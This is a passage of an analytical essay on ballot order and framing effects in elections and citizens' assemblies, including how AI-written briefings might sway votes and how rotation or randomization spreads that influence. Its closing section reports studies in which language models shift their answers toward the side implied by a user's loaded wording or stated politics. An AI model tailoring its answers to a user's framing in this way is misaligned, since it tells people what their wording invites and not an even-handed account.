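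Some voters choose a party and then number its column straight down. Elections ACT's *Review of the Electoral Act 1992* (1999) found in a sample of ballot papers that 22.6% of votes in the 1998 election followed this pattern, down from 25.2% in 1995. Rotating the order of names across versions of the ballot spread these voters' first preferences evenly. But each candidate was at the top of only one version, so when a candidate was eliminated, all of their straight-down votes passed to the same neighbor.

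Hawkey gives an example from Tasmania, where the only version with candidate B at the top begins BDAEC. If a column received 10,000 votes and 22.6% of voters numbered straight down it, each of the five candidates would start with 452 of these straight-down votes. If B then dropped out, all 452 of B's would go to D. In one ACT electorate in 1998, only 110 votes separated the last three Labor candidates. According to Hawkey, the electoral commission concluded that voting straight down the column had helped two members win seats that year.

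In 1997, the ACT's legislature had already rejected a fix that would have added a second version for each candidate, with the names below the top one reversed. That would have split B's votes between two neighbors and given the other candidates none. Elections ACT proposed 20 versions for five candidates and 42 for seven, so that every candidate would come second under every other. Williams's formula gives the same numbers. The territory eventually adopted more versions, and Elections ACT's *ballot papers* page now lists 60 for five-member electorates.

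The 60 versions share these votes equally down to the third preference, but only at the start of the count. Hawkey points out that when candidates win seats during the count, some of their papers stay with them, so the different orders may no longer be equally common among the remaining papers. A scheme that balances first choices may therefore not balance a count with several rounds.

Hawkey also found a sign of unequal effects. In Tasmania's 2006 election, stronger candidates received up to three times as many straight-down votes as weaker ones. Some voters had probably picked their favorite, found that name at the top, and then numbered the rest in sequence. Rotating the names would not divide those votes equally, and it shouldn't, because they partly express a real preference.

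### Errors that no order removes

An option can also benefit from being next to a strong one. In the 2003 recall, Shue and Luttmer found that minor candidates' vote shares almost doubled when they were listed next to a major candidate. They attribute most of this to voters marking the wrong name by accident, and estimate that these mistakes made up at least 0.25% of all votes. Rotation usually kept the same names together. For example, Burton and Bly-Chester were directly above and below Cruz Bustamante, the leading Democrat, except where a column or page break separated them.

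A Williams design would have shared these accidental votes more evenly among the minor candidates, but the major candidates would still have lost them. After adjusting for popularity, Shue and Luttmer estimate that Bustamante lost 63% more than Arnold Schwarzenegger, the Republican who won. Errors were more common in precincts with many Democratic, low-income or poorly educated voters. If the two candidates had tied at 47%, the difference would have given Schwarzenegger an edge of 0.06 percentage points.

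Shue and Luttmer recommend better voting machines and clearer separation between the boxes, since no set of orders can fix this. Likewise, if residents reading an AI briefing confuse two similar housing plans, changing the order may spread their mistakes across the plans, but clearer names would prevent some of them.

Where neighboring options do matter, the organizers can choose a design that fits the number of members and options. An assembly of 100 people with five options can't show all 120 orders, but it could show each of five rotated orders to 20 members. A Williams design would show each of ten orders to 10 members, and the 20-order design would show each order to 5.

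## Votes that follow the presentation

Balancing the presentations stops any one of them from deciding the outcome, but votes that depend on the presentation are still counted. In the assembly of 100 described earlier, 25 members vote for whichever side their AI briefing favors. If half of them get each framing on average, they add an average of 12.5 votes to each side. This favors neither side, but the organizers' draw still decides how a quarter of the assembly votes.

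### The pull toward one half

Suppose a share c of the voters is consistent, and a fraction p of these consistent voters says yes. Everyone else follows one of two opposed framings, which the organizers use equally often. The expected yes vote is then

cp + (1 − c)/2

This equals 1/2 + c(p − 1/2), so the distance between the result and an even split shrinks by the factor c.

If 75% of voters are consistent, 70% of those vote yes, and the inconsistent voters split evenly, the total yes vote is 65%. A proposal that needs two-thirds fails, although more than two-thirds of the consistent voters support it. It would need 72.2% of them to pass. If only half of all voters were consistent, it would need 83.3% of them. If fewer than a third were consistent, it would fail even if all of them voted yes.

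The pull makes passing easier when the threshold is below one half. For example, an assembly might keep any proposal with at least 40% support for a second round. If 75% of members are consistent, a proposal that only 37% of those members like would get through.

A simple majority among consistent voters remains a majority overall, because the total is above one half exactly when p is. Its lead is smaller, though, so chance is more likely to reverse the result.

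Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, likewise note that splitting referendum voters evenly between two wordings biases the result toward 50%, which can change the outcome if the law requires a supermajority. They suggest that in such cases the choices of consistent voters alone may be the best guide. Goldin and Reck (2019), in *The Analysis of Survey Data with Framing Effects*, find that pooling survey answers across framings "generally does not identify a useful parameter." The pooled figure depends partly on what people think and partly on the mix of framings the researcher chose.

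### Ballots filled in by pattern

Some ballots may express no view of the options. Atsusaka (2024), in *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates*, studied ballots laid out as a grid, with a row for each candidate and a column for each rank. A voter who fills in the diagonal ranks the candidates in the order printed. This is the donkey vote, the straight-down voting that caused trouble in Canberra. Other voters may fill in a zigzag or a line with one sharp bend.

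Before the November 2022 elections, Atsusaka asked 354 Alaskans to rank the four candidates for the US House and the four for the US Senate. Another 258 people in Oakland, California, ranked ten candidates for mayor. The survey fully randomized the order of the names. Of the 264 estimates of a position's effect on a particular candidate, 240 were statistically insignificant.

If the Alaskans had all ranked by preference, the random order would have put each of the 24 possible shapes on about 4% of ballots, however popular the candidates were. Some shapes, notably the diagonal, were much more common. Each person also ranked the same candidates twice, once with every rank required and once with the lower ranks optional. Someone ranking by a fixed preference would draw a different shape when the order of the names changed. No more than 3% saw the names in the same order twice, but 31% drew the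 same shape both times in the House race and 37% did in the Senate race.

Patterns seem rarer in real elections, where voters have more reason to take care. Alaska rotates the order of names by district, so Atsusaka could compare how often a given ranking appeared where it formed the diagonal and where it didn't. The differences suggest that about 0.6% to 3% of ballots in the 2022 Senate race were donkey votes. This range excludes the other patterns and covers only voters who ranked all four candidates.

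Atsusaka concludes that pattern ranking may affect results even when the order is fully randomized, and suggests looking for a remedy other than randomization. The study shows that the patterns persist, but it doesn't show that they have changed a winner. Full randomization should spread them evenly over the candidates, so they favor nobody on average, but they can still keep a candidate from getting a majority. If 10% of voters in a four-way race follow a pattern, a candidate who is the first choice of 52% of the other voters gets only 49.3% of first choices overall, and the count goes to another round.

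### Estimating what consistent voters want

A single ballot doesn't show whether the voter would have voted differently after another briefing. Organizers could ask everyone to vote twice, once after each framing, but Goldin and Reck warn that the order in which people see the framings may affect their choices. Their method needs only one choice from each person.

Their main example is an internet company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. Suppose 40% of customers give permission when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. Customers who opt in have gone against the default, so they would presumably also give permission when doing so takes no effort. This means that 40% give permission under either policy. Likewise, the 35% who opt out would refuse under either. The remaining 25% follow the default. Among the consistent customers, the share that gives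 permission is therefore

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) = 53%

The assembly has exactly these proportions, so its organizers could estimate the 53% from the totals in the two groups without knowing which members followed their briefing.

The calculation rests on four assumptions. The first is that the framing doesn't change what people actually prefer, so the method doesn't apply if the briefings give people different reasons. The second is that the groups are comparable, which random assignment ensures. Goldin and Reck also assume that people who would choose the same option under both framings really prefer it. This fails if some other bias affects their choices under both framings, which could happen if all of an AI system's briefings lean the same way. Finally, they assume that the framing pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

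Goldin and Reck applied the method to pension enrollment at a large US health care and insurance firm. In April 1998 the firm stopped asking new employees to opt in and began enrolling them automatically unless they opted out. Enrollment was 49.1% under the old policy and 85.9% under the new one. These figures imply that 63.2% of employees were consistent, and that 77.7% of this group preferred to enroll. An even mix of the two policies would have produced 67.5% enrollment, about ten points below the consistent group's 77.7%. The firm didn't assign policies at random, but the employees hired before and after the switch had similar characteristics.

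### What the followers might prefer

People who follow a framing may still have a preference. Under the four assumptions, the share of the whole group that prefers an option lies between the shares that vote for it under the two framings. In the assembly, support for the proposal could be from 40%, if all the followers prefer no, to 65%, if they all prefer yes. We therefore can't tell from the pooled 52.5% or the estimated 53% which side has the true majority.

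Goldin and Reck extend the internet example to show how customers who follow the default could reverse the result. Suppose a change in the setting, such as more time to decide, makes customers less sensitive to the default. The share giving permission rises to 45% under opt-in and falls to 50% under opt-out, so 95% of customers are now consistent. Only a quarter of the 20% who stopped following the default want to give permission, so the share in favor among consistent customers drops from 53% to 47%.

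If the assembly's members reacted to extra time in the same way, the proposal would narrowly fail instead of narrowly passing. Averaging over framings could never reveal this, because it splits the followers evenly between the two sides, whatever they would decide on reflection. Extra time or a simpler briefing might do more for these members than a better rotation.

Goldin and Reck tried to narrow the range of 49.1% to 85.9% for the pension data. If employees who followed the default had the same preferences as consistent employees of the same income, age, sex and race, about 75% of all employees preferred to enroll. A model in which people follow the default when they have little at stake gives 69%. An assembly of 100 is too small for adjustments this detailed.

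### People who react against the framing

Some people may move away from what a briefing suggests. A member who distrusts AI might read a favorable briefing as a sales pitch and vote no, then read an unfavorable one as a scare story and vote yes. Suppose an assembly includes 30 such members:

| Members | Number | Yes votes under pro-yes framing | Yes votes under pro-no framing |
|---|---|---|---|
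| Always vote yes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always vote no | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the framing | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Defy the framing | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 40 |

Only 35 members are consistent, although the two totals are so close that the briefing hardly seems to matter. Anyone who assumed that nobody defies the framing would wrongly conclude that 95 members were consistent and 5 were followers.

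The proposal fails under both framings, but as many as 75 members may prefer it, counting the 10 who always vote yes and all 65 whose votes depend on the framing. Goldin and Reck call it surprising that most people can choose one option under every observed framing while most prefer the other. By their formula, an observer who saw only the totals of 45 and 40 and couldn't rule out defiance could conclude only that true support is between zero and 85%.

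Defiance also biases the estimate of support among consistent voters. The method gives 42.1% in favor (40 out of 95), while the true figure is 28.6% (10 out of 35). The error is again toward one half, because the method counts half of the defiers as consistent yes voters and half as consistent no voters. The pooled count, at 42.5%, is slightly worse. *Framing Effects in Survey Research* (2016), an earlier version of Goldin and Reck's survey article, describes the same general pattern, in which the adjusted figure is biased but less so than the pooled one. Both figures still correctly show that most consistent voters are opposed.

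Organizers can't prove that nobody defies the framing, but they can look for signs of defiance. If the pro-yes briefing moved women toward yes and men away from yes, for instance, the assumption would be wrong. Goldin and Reck checked their pension data this way and found higher enrollment under the opt-out policy in every group of employees. The check can miss defiers scattered across all the groups.

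### Counting only choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a more cautious way to handle choices that depend on the frame. They treat one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If the person's choices conflict across frames, they rank neither option above the other. In the assembly, 40 members would count as better served by yes, 35 by no, and the other 25 by neither.

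This avoids guessing what the 25 really want. Goldin and Reck object that it also gives no information about the people whom the framing affects. They add that researchers usually see each person under only one frame, so they can't tell whose choices conflict. Salant and Rubinstein, who define a similar relation, have a more basic reservation. They consider it a strong assumption that choices reveal well-being at all, and agreement across frames doesn't remove that doubt.

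The rule also can't settle a vote by itself, since Bernheim and Rangel designed it to judge what is better for an individual. For groups, they rule out an outcome only if everyone unambiguously chooses some alternative over it. If one member always chooses yes and another always chooses no, neither outcome is ruled out.

Their discussion does contain an argument against averaging. They consider following whichever choice a person makes more often, and see two problems with this. Anyone can invent more variations of a frame, so the number of frames that favor an option means little. And a rare frame may be the one in which people understand the choice best. Averaging also relies on counting frames. A voter who says yes under two of three equally common framings contributes two-thirds of a yes vote to the expected total, even if the third framing is the only clear one.

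### Publishing results by framing

Random assignment can also measure how much a vote depends on the presentation. The organizers could mark each ballot with a letter for its framing, but no name, and publish the yes share for each letter. If a proposal got 65% under one framing and 40% under the other, everyone could see a difference that the pooled result hides. The 25-point gap would be the share of followers minus the share of defiers, so at least a quarter of the voters would be presentation-dependent.

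The organizers could use an agreement rule to decide a vote from the kind of range that Bloem and Rahman recommend. A proposal would pass only if it reached the threshold under every framing. The table, which leaves out random error, compares this rule with the pooled count and with Goldin and Reck's estimate for consistent voters.

| Voters | Threshold | Yes under each framing | Pooled count | Estimate for consistent voters | Agreement rule |
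|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% always yes, 35% always no, 25% follow | Simple majority | 65% and 40% | 52.5%, passes | 53.3%, passes | Framings disagree |
| 52.5% always yes, 22.5% always no, 25% follow | Two-thirds | 77.5% and 52.5% | 65%, fails | 70%, passes | Framings disagree |
| 10% always yes, 25% always no, 35% follow, 30% defy | Simple majority | 45% and 40% | 42.5%, fails | 42.1%, fails | Fails under both |

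In the last row, the groups reject the proposal under both framings, even though up to 75% of the voters may prefer it. Agreement between groups doesn't mean that the individuals in them are consistent. Comparing the groups also can't reveal any influence that all the briefings share.

The agreement rule is much stricter than the pooled count. If nobody votes against the direction of the framing, a proposal passes only if the consistent yes voters reach the threshold on their own. When 75% of voters are consistent, more than two-thirds of them must support a proposal for it to win a simple majority under both framings, and no proposal can pass when half or fewer are consistent.

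Treating every disagreement between framings as a rejection would therefore favor the status quo. The organizers could instead reject a proposal only if it falls short under every framing. Disagreement would then be a third outcome, which might lead to further discussion and a second vote.

Small groups make all of these figures uncertain. If the assembly is a random sample of residents and 50 members get each framing, the formula in Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018) gives the 53% estimate a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. This is far too large to show which side the majority of consistent residents favor. The pension estimate, based on 9,887 employees, had a standard error of 0.6 points.

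### Equal votes

Basing the result only on consistent voters conflicts with the principle that everyone's vote counts equally. The estimate uses group totals, so nobody would learn that their vote had been discounted, but some votes would still have no effect on the result.

Counting only consistent voters might also give higher earners more influence. In the pension data, employees earning more than $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning less than $20,000, after accounting for age, race and sex. But choosing a pension differs from voting on a housing plan, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for political votes.

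Whether the discount is acceptable depends partly on why people follow a framing. If they follow it because they care little about the result, ignoring them does limited harm. But they may follow it because they have less education or less experience with such decisions, and have as much at stake as anyone else. Goldin and Reck model both possibilities. They also mention a third view, that people whose choices change with the frame have no preference that ought to count. Their pension estimates suggest that between 56% and 71% of the followers preferred to enroll, which is some evidence against that view.

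In a simple majority vote, organizers have little reason to discount any voters, because the pooled count is expected to favor the same side as the consistent voters. The conflict does arise for supermajorities, because votes that follow the presentation pull the pooled share toward one half. Organizers who are free to set the threshold could count every ballot and lower the threshold to allow for this pull. If a pilot found that 75% of voters were consistent, a pooled threshold of 62.5% would correspond to two-thirds of the consistent voters.

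The agreement rule counts every ballot but gives voters unequal influence, because the group that sees the less favorable framing usually decides whether a proposal passes. In an assembly of 100, the votes of 50 people may decide the outcome, while the other 50 could change their votes without affecting it. Assigning the framings randomly at least gives everyone an equal chance of being in the deciding group.

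### Extreme framings as vetoes

The agreement rule also gives power to whoever can add a framing. If the voters in the second row of the table needed only a simple majority, the proposal would pass under both framings, with 77.5% and 52.5%. If an opponent then added an alarming third framing under which support dropped to 45%, the proposal would fail under the agreement rule. With equal weights, the pooled count would fall from 65% to 58.3%, and the proposal would still pass.

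Any rule that requires agreement has this weakness. Bernheim and Rangel note that considering more choice situations can only reduce the number of clear verdicts. When Goldin and Reck consider several framings of different strength, the two most extreme framings determine who counts as consistent.

Bernheim and Rangel's remedy is to exclude situations in which people misunderstood their options. They imagine someone who picks one option when hearing both described aloud, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room turns out to have been too dark to read in, the choice based on the spoken description is the better guide. The lighting is the reason to exclude the other choice, so nobody has to decide in advance which option is better for the person.

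A comprehension test could play a similar role for AI briefings. Organizers could try each framing on people outside the assembly and drop any that left them with false beliefs about the proposal. They would need to do this before the vote, or the losing side could always blame the framing that hurt it. For doubtful cases, Bernheim and Rangel suggest checking whether the conclusion changes when the suspect situation is left out. Organizers could likewise publish the result with and without the doubtful framing.

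A test like this can't detect a framing that is accurate but one-sided, so the veto remains a risk. The veto would do less damage if a difference in outcome between framings triggered a second vote instead of defeating the proposal. If the outcomes differed again, the organizers could use a simple majority of all the ballots. An extreme framing could then delay a proposal but not block it on its own.

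## Random error in small assemblies and groups that talk

Even fair coin tosses rarely split exactly in half, so part of the AI's influence stays in the count as random error. The size of this error depends mostly on how many separate draws the organizers make. In the assembly of 100, 25 members follow whichever framing they receive, so the share of followers, g, is 0.25.

### One draw for everyone

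A single draw gives the proposal either 65% or 40%, always 12.5 points above or below its average of 52.5%. A larger electorate in the same proportions, even a million voters, would have the same error because the organizers would still be tossing only one coin.

The Queen Elisabeth competition in Belgium, a major contest for young musicians, has the same problem. It draws the playing order by lot at the start, and two finalists then perform on each of six evenings. The Strad (2026) reports that the cello final still used this format that year. Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, examined the 132 finalists in eleven piano competitions between 1952 and 1991. Pianists who played on the first evening, or first on any evening, were less likely to finish near the top. Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996), in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, had already found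 that playing on the fifth day improved a finalist's chances. Glejser and Heyndels (2001), in *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions*, analyzed all the piano and violin contests from 1956 to 1999 and also found that later performers did better on average.

One likely reason is that every finalist plays a concerto composed for the occasion. The concerto is new to the judges too, and they may become less severe as they get used to it. The resulting errors have lasting effects. Ginsburgh and van Ours, in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used the lottery to separate the effect of a high rank from that of talent, since playing order is unrelated to ability. A better rank in itself led to more recordings and higher ratings from critics later.

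Ginsburgh concludes that in this case "randomness appears to be unfair," although every pianist had the same chance of a good slot. Adding judges wouldn't fix this, because they would all hear the same sequence and tend to err in the same direction. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya (2017) found in *Order effects in the results of song contests* that a randomly assigned running order also influenced expert judges at the New Wave song contest. An AI system can give each reader a different order, which a live contest can't easily do for its judges.

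### A draw for each member

Under independent randomization, each follower's vote depends on a separate coin toss. The usual measure of the resulting error is the standard deviation. About two-thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the average, and about 95% within two.

Each follower adds either one yes vote or none, which is half a vote above or below the average. Independent errors partly cancel, so their combined size grows only with the square root of their number. For 25 followers, the standard deviation is 0.5 × √25 = 2.5 votes. As a share of n voters, it is

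√(g/4n)

This gives 2.5 percentage points for 100 people and 0.025 points for a million. In the larger vote, random error would typically move about 250 votes, far too few to threaten a proposal with average support of 52.5%. In the assembly, the same proposal would get 50 votes or fewer in about 21% of draws. That is much better than the 50% risk under a single draw, but still considerable for a proposal that most of the consistent voters support.

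Rotation guarantees that exactly 50 members get each framing, but if members take their seats at random, it only reduces the standard deviation from 2.5 points to about 2.2. Rotation balances the whole assembly, while the error comes only from the followers, and nobody knows who they are. The 50 members with the pro-yes framing might include 10 followers or 15.

The exact formula for rotation is √(g(1 − g)/(4(n − 1))). If everyone were a follower, g would be 1 and the error would disappear. With g at 0.25, rotation removes only about 13% of the error. The organizers could do better by asking members beforehand how firm their views are and dividing the less certain members evenly between the framings. If this identified all 25 followers, the split would be 12 to 13 and the remaining error would be half a vote.

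### One framing per table

Members of an assembly usually discuss the issue in small groups, and they may compare briefings. The organizers can prevent this within a group by giving all its members the same framing.

Suppose the assembly sits at ten tables of ten, and the organizers toss a coin for each table. If the followers are spread evenly, with two or three at each table, each toss decides 2.5 votes on average. Each table's vote is then 1.25 above or below its expected count, and the standard deviation for ten tables is 1.25 × √10, or about 4 points. If members sit at random, some tables will have more followers than others, and the standard deviation rises to about 4.5 points.

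Fixing the split helps much more here than it did with individual members. If a coin toss assigns each of the ten tables, they divide five to five only about a quarter of the time, and one framing gets seven or more tables about a third of the time. If the organizers instead draw exactly five tables for each framing, and members sit at random, the standard deviation drops from 4.5 points to 2.2. This is the same as under rotation by seat, because five randomly filled tables are a random half of the assembly. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, similarly note that in medical trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment, restricting the randomization to balanced allocations is likely to help most when there are few units to assign.

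| Assignment of framings in the assembly of 100 | Standard deviation | Chance that the proposal fails or ties |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 12.5 points | 50% |
| Coin toss for each member | 2.5 points | 21% |
| Exactly 50 members for each framing | 2.2 points | 18% |
| Coin toss for each table, followers spread evenly | 4 points | 32% |
| Exactly five tables for each framing, random seating | 2.2 points | 18% |

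These figures assume that members don't change each other's votes. If followers persuade others at their table, each framing moves more votes. For example, if each table's coin toss decided four votes instead of 2.5, the standard deviation would rise to 6.3 points.

There is some evidence that opinions spread this way. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied online discussions among 617 people in 116 small groups, and used an AI model to rate each statement from 0 (opposing the proposal under discussion) to 2 (supporting it). A one-unit increase in a group's average rating went with a 1.6-point shift toward the proposal on a ten-point opinion scale. Among people who had said nothing about that proposal, the shift was still 1.2 points. The association was stronger when speakers supported their views with examples, which an AI briefing could easily supply. But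 Goyal and colleagues didn't assign the opinions that people expressed, so something else, such as the briefing materials, may have caused both the statements and the shifts.

Other evidence suggests that a participant's discussion table matters less. J-PAL's *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences*, a summary of randomized experiments, reports that group discussion doesn't necessarily produce conformity, and that neither group size nor the moderator's style affected individual opinions. However, these experiments varied the groups' makeup and how they were run, and a difference in briefings might have a larger effect.

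### The New Haven experiment

In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) gave different groups different material for part of a weekend Deliberative Poll. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of people receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. Participants answer the same questions before and after.

In March 2002, 132 residents of New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns considered whether to expand service at the local airport and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses. The researchers assigned people at random to sixteen groups. They then drew eight groups to discuss the airport on Saturday morning and taxes in the afternoon, while the other eight did the reverse. On Sunday, all the groups returned to both issues.

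The table shows average attitudes to tax sharing on a scale from −1 to 1. Higher numbers mean more support for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over leaving each town in control of its own revenue.

| Groups | Before the weekend | After the first session | End of the weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes first | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Airport first | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |

After one session, the two halves were 0.25 apart in their attitudes. In the groups that had discussed taxes, voluntary sharing would have beaten every other option in head-to-head votes, while in the other groups sharing encouraged by the state would have won. By the end of the weekend, voluntary sharing was the winner in both halves, and the gap in attitudes had shrunk to 0.02.

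Opinions about the airport moved less, and the difference between the two halves after the first session was not statistically significant. Farrar and colleagues think this was because people already knew more about the issue. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. An assembly on a familiar topic may therefore have fewer followers and less random error. With 4 followers instead of 25, the standard deviation under independent randomization would be 1 point.

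The experiment compared people who had discussed an issue with people who had not, and they probably differ more than people who hear two framings of the same issue. With only sixteen groups, it could also have missed a modest lasting effect of order. Still, it suggests that organizers should let every table discuss both framings before the vote, with half the tables starting on each. Farrar and colleagues saw a similar advantage in their own design because everyone eventually discussed both issues. If hearing the second framing reduced the number of followers from 25 to 10, with one at each table, a coin toss for each table would leave a standard deviation of about 1.6 points.

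### Mixing framings at the same table

The organizers could also give different framings to people at the same table. Members would then pass on what they had read, and a follower with the pro-yes briefing might hear the best points of the pro-no briefing from someone sitting nearby. Medical researchers call this contamination, and Hemming and Taljaard point out that it predictably shrinks the measured difference between the groups.

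Suppose spillover halves the difference between the two framings in the assembly. The yes votes would be about 59% and 46% instead of 65% and 40%. Organizers who published the results by framing would see a gap of 12.5 points and might conclude that only an eighth of the members were followers. Goldin and Reck's method for estimating what consistent voters want also relies on the gap, so spillover would distort its estimate too.

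The effect on the vote itself could be good or bad. If followers hear both sides and then make up their own minds, fewer votes depend on the draw and the random error falls. But a table might instead adopt whichever framing its most confident member received. The followers at that table would then vote together again, much as if the organizers had tossed one coin for the table. The measured gap between framings would be small in both cases, so the organizers couldn't use it to tell which had happened. They could check for the second case by testing whether votes varied more from table to table than chance would explain, although with ten small tables they would get only a rough answer.

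Hemming and Taljaard advise researchers to assign individuals wherever possible, because assigning whole groups requires more participants and can introduce other biases. In *Addressing treatment contamination in the design and analysis of trials*, Magill, Ismail and colleagues (2015) predicted that assigning groups would be more efficient only if contamination was high, the groups were small and outcomes within each group were only modestly similar. Tables of ten are small, and contamination is likely to be high among people who meet to talk.

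But medical researchers want to measure the difference between treatments, so they lose information to contamination. An assembly mainly wants a decision that doesn't depend on the briefing, so it benefits if members can remove the difference by comparing notes. Mixed tables seem better for reaching a decision, provided that moderators make sure members discuss both briefings. Single-framing tables are better for measuring the AI's influence, but ten of them are barely enough. According to Hemming and Taljaard, a trial needs at least eight groups, four for each treatment, before the standard test can give a statistically significant result.

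The New Haven schedule could serve both purposes. Each table would discuss one framing in the morning and take an anonymous straw poll, then discuss the other framing before the final vote. The straw poll would measure the difference in votes between the framings before members had heard both.

### When luck can change the result

Random error matters only in fairly close votes. As a rough guide, a result is safe if the proposal's average support is more than two standard deviations from the threshold. For a simple majority in an assembly of 100 with 25 followers, independent randomization makes the result uncertain when average support is between 45% and 55%. With one coin toss per table, the range is about 42% to 58%. With a single draw, any proposal with average support between 37.5% and 62.5% can pass or fail on the toss. In an independently randomized referendum with a million voters,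 the range is 49.95% to 50.05%, or 500 votes on either side of half.

Some assemblies decide questions by a single vote. In October 2023, after round-table discussions, members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on drugs policy voted on how the law should treat cannabis. *Citizens’ Assembly votes to end current approach to possession of drugs* (Irish Times, 2023) reports that legalization led an earlier count by 36 votes to 23, but lost to a health-led approach by 39 to 38 after the other options were eliminated. The Journal reported that one member later complained that nobody had properly explained the voting, and that some people had marked only one option instead of ranking several.

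One person changing sides would have reversed that result. If 4 of the 77 people in the final count had been followers, and a coin toss had decided which framing each received, the standard deviation of each side's total would have been one vote.

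## What can be varied when an AI does the presenting

So far, an AI briefing has meant a finished text in two versions. In practice, an AI system may list the options, summarize documents, answer members' questions and later condense members' statements into a report. Organizers can randomize something at each of these steps, but they have much more control over a text they have read in advance than over a live conversation.

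### Lists and recommendations

When a member asks an assistant to compare five housing plans, one plan has to come first. The organizers can have the assistant describe each plan separately and use ordinary software to shuffle the descriptions for each member. An auditor can check that shuffle more easily than an order the model was told to pick at random.

If the member asks which plan is best, the order in which the plans enter the model can affect its choice, so shuffling the output isn't enough. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave six general-purpose language models 1,700 multiple-choice exam questions eight times each, with the options once in their original order, once reversed and six times in random orders. No model's accuracy varied by more than 2.6 percentage points, but individual answers changed much more. With the options reversed,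 GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 correct answers and gained 62. On another 52 questions, it switched from one wrong answer to another.

Much of this variation has little to do with order. When Song and colleagues asked each question eight times without changing the order, GPT-6.1-sol gave more than one answer to 18% of them. Across the six models, reordering raised the share of questions with changing answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The increase was about 26 points for Jev, a commercial model designed to choose from a list, so a model designed for that task isn't necessarily less sensitive to order.

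Unlike an exam question, a housing plan has no correct answer to check a recommendation against, so a member would have no way to notice that the recommendation depended on the order. If the organizers shuffle the plans before each request, they at least spread any advantage of an early position across the plans.

### Where a summary appears and which way it leans

The experiment in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* varied the placement and slant of a summary. Its 2,004 participants looked at mock search results on four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms. The table shows how far each kind of summary moved people compared with no summary, in standard deviations of their answers. The last column is the shift that an even mix of the two would leave.

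| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 | −0.01 |
| Intended behavior | +0.09 | −0.21 | −0.06 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 | −0.23 | −0.09 |

The two slants almost cancel for attitudes. For policy support, the outcome most like a vote, only the harm summaries had a clear effect, so an even mix would leave people slightly less supportive. This imbalance may be due to chance, since the difference in strength between the two slants was not statistically significant. A sample of 2,004 people was too small to settle whether the two slants are equally strong, so a small pilot before an assembly would be too.

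Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, by 0.10 standard deviations for benefit summaries and 0.17 for harm summaries. Only the difference for harm summaries was significant by itself. Placement had no detectable effect on intended behavior or policy support.

Varying where a single summary appears is a poor substitute for varying its slant. A summary of harms pushes readers in the same direction from either position, so alternating positions only averages a stronger push with a weaker one. Organizers with one summary would do better to put it in the middle of the page for everyone. Alternating makes sense when the page has two opposed summaries, since one has to come first.

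Benefit summaries also changed attitudes more among people who knew less about the issue and among people who trusted AI more. Organizers who survey members beforehand to balance the groups could ask about both issue knowledge and trust in AI.

### Framings that change in the rewriting

An AI system may also change the slant of a text while summarizing it. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four models summarize 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model then labeled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 14.5% to 34.5% on the reviews and from about 22% to 26% on the interviews.

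Complete reversals were rare. Most changes in the interviews were between neutral and negative, in both directions, while most in the reviews were from positive to neutral. Alessa and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and three small open models, so current systems may do better. Tone is also only one part of framing. Still, organizers who give a summarizer a pro-yes text and a pro-no text can't assume that the two summaries will be equally strong.

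For a fixed briefing, this is easy to deal with. The organizers can generate both summaries in advance, ask supporters and opponents of the proposal to read them, and then freeze the text.

### Conversations that drift

Organizers can also script several opening messages for a conversation and assign one at random. After that, the member's wording affects what the AI says.

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about contentious topics such as immigration and gun control. Pairs of questions differed only in their loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants." All seven open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) moved toward the side the wording suggested. On a five-point scale, the average gap between answers to the two wordings was 0.51 to 1.55 points for multiple choice and 0.27 to 0.92 for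 free text. In 16.9% of pairs, changing the terms reversed which side the model supported. The three closed models also moved in the suggested direction, but switched sides in only 4.2% of pairs.

Loaded assumptions had a larger effect on average than loaded terms. So a question that mentions pressure on public services may get a different answer from one that mentions economic growth. Models' answers also varied with information about the user. In the eight models with enough usable answers, the gap between answers to self-described liberals and conservatives was 0.61 to 1.48 points.

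Macmillan-Scott and colleagues didn't tell the models to take a side, and each exchange was a single question. A model told to stress the case for yes might be less influenced by the user's wording, but a long conversation gives the user many more chances to influence it.

Suppose 50 members of the assembly get each framing, and 20 in each half use loaded terms that make the AI drift toward their own side. If 12 of each 20 lean toward yes, 54 members end up with a pro-yes conversation and 46 with a pro-no one. If followers are as likely as other members to get each kind, the expected yes vote rises from 52.5 to 53.5, and the gap between the two halves shrinks from 25 points to 15. The random draw can't prevent this, because the drift happens afterwards and favors the side whose supporters use more loaded language.

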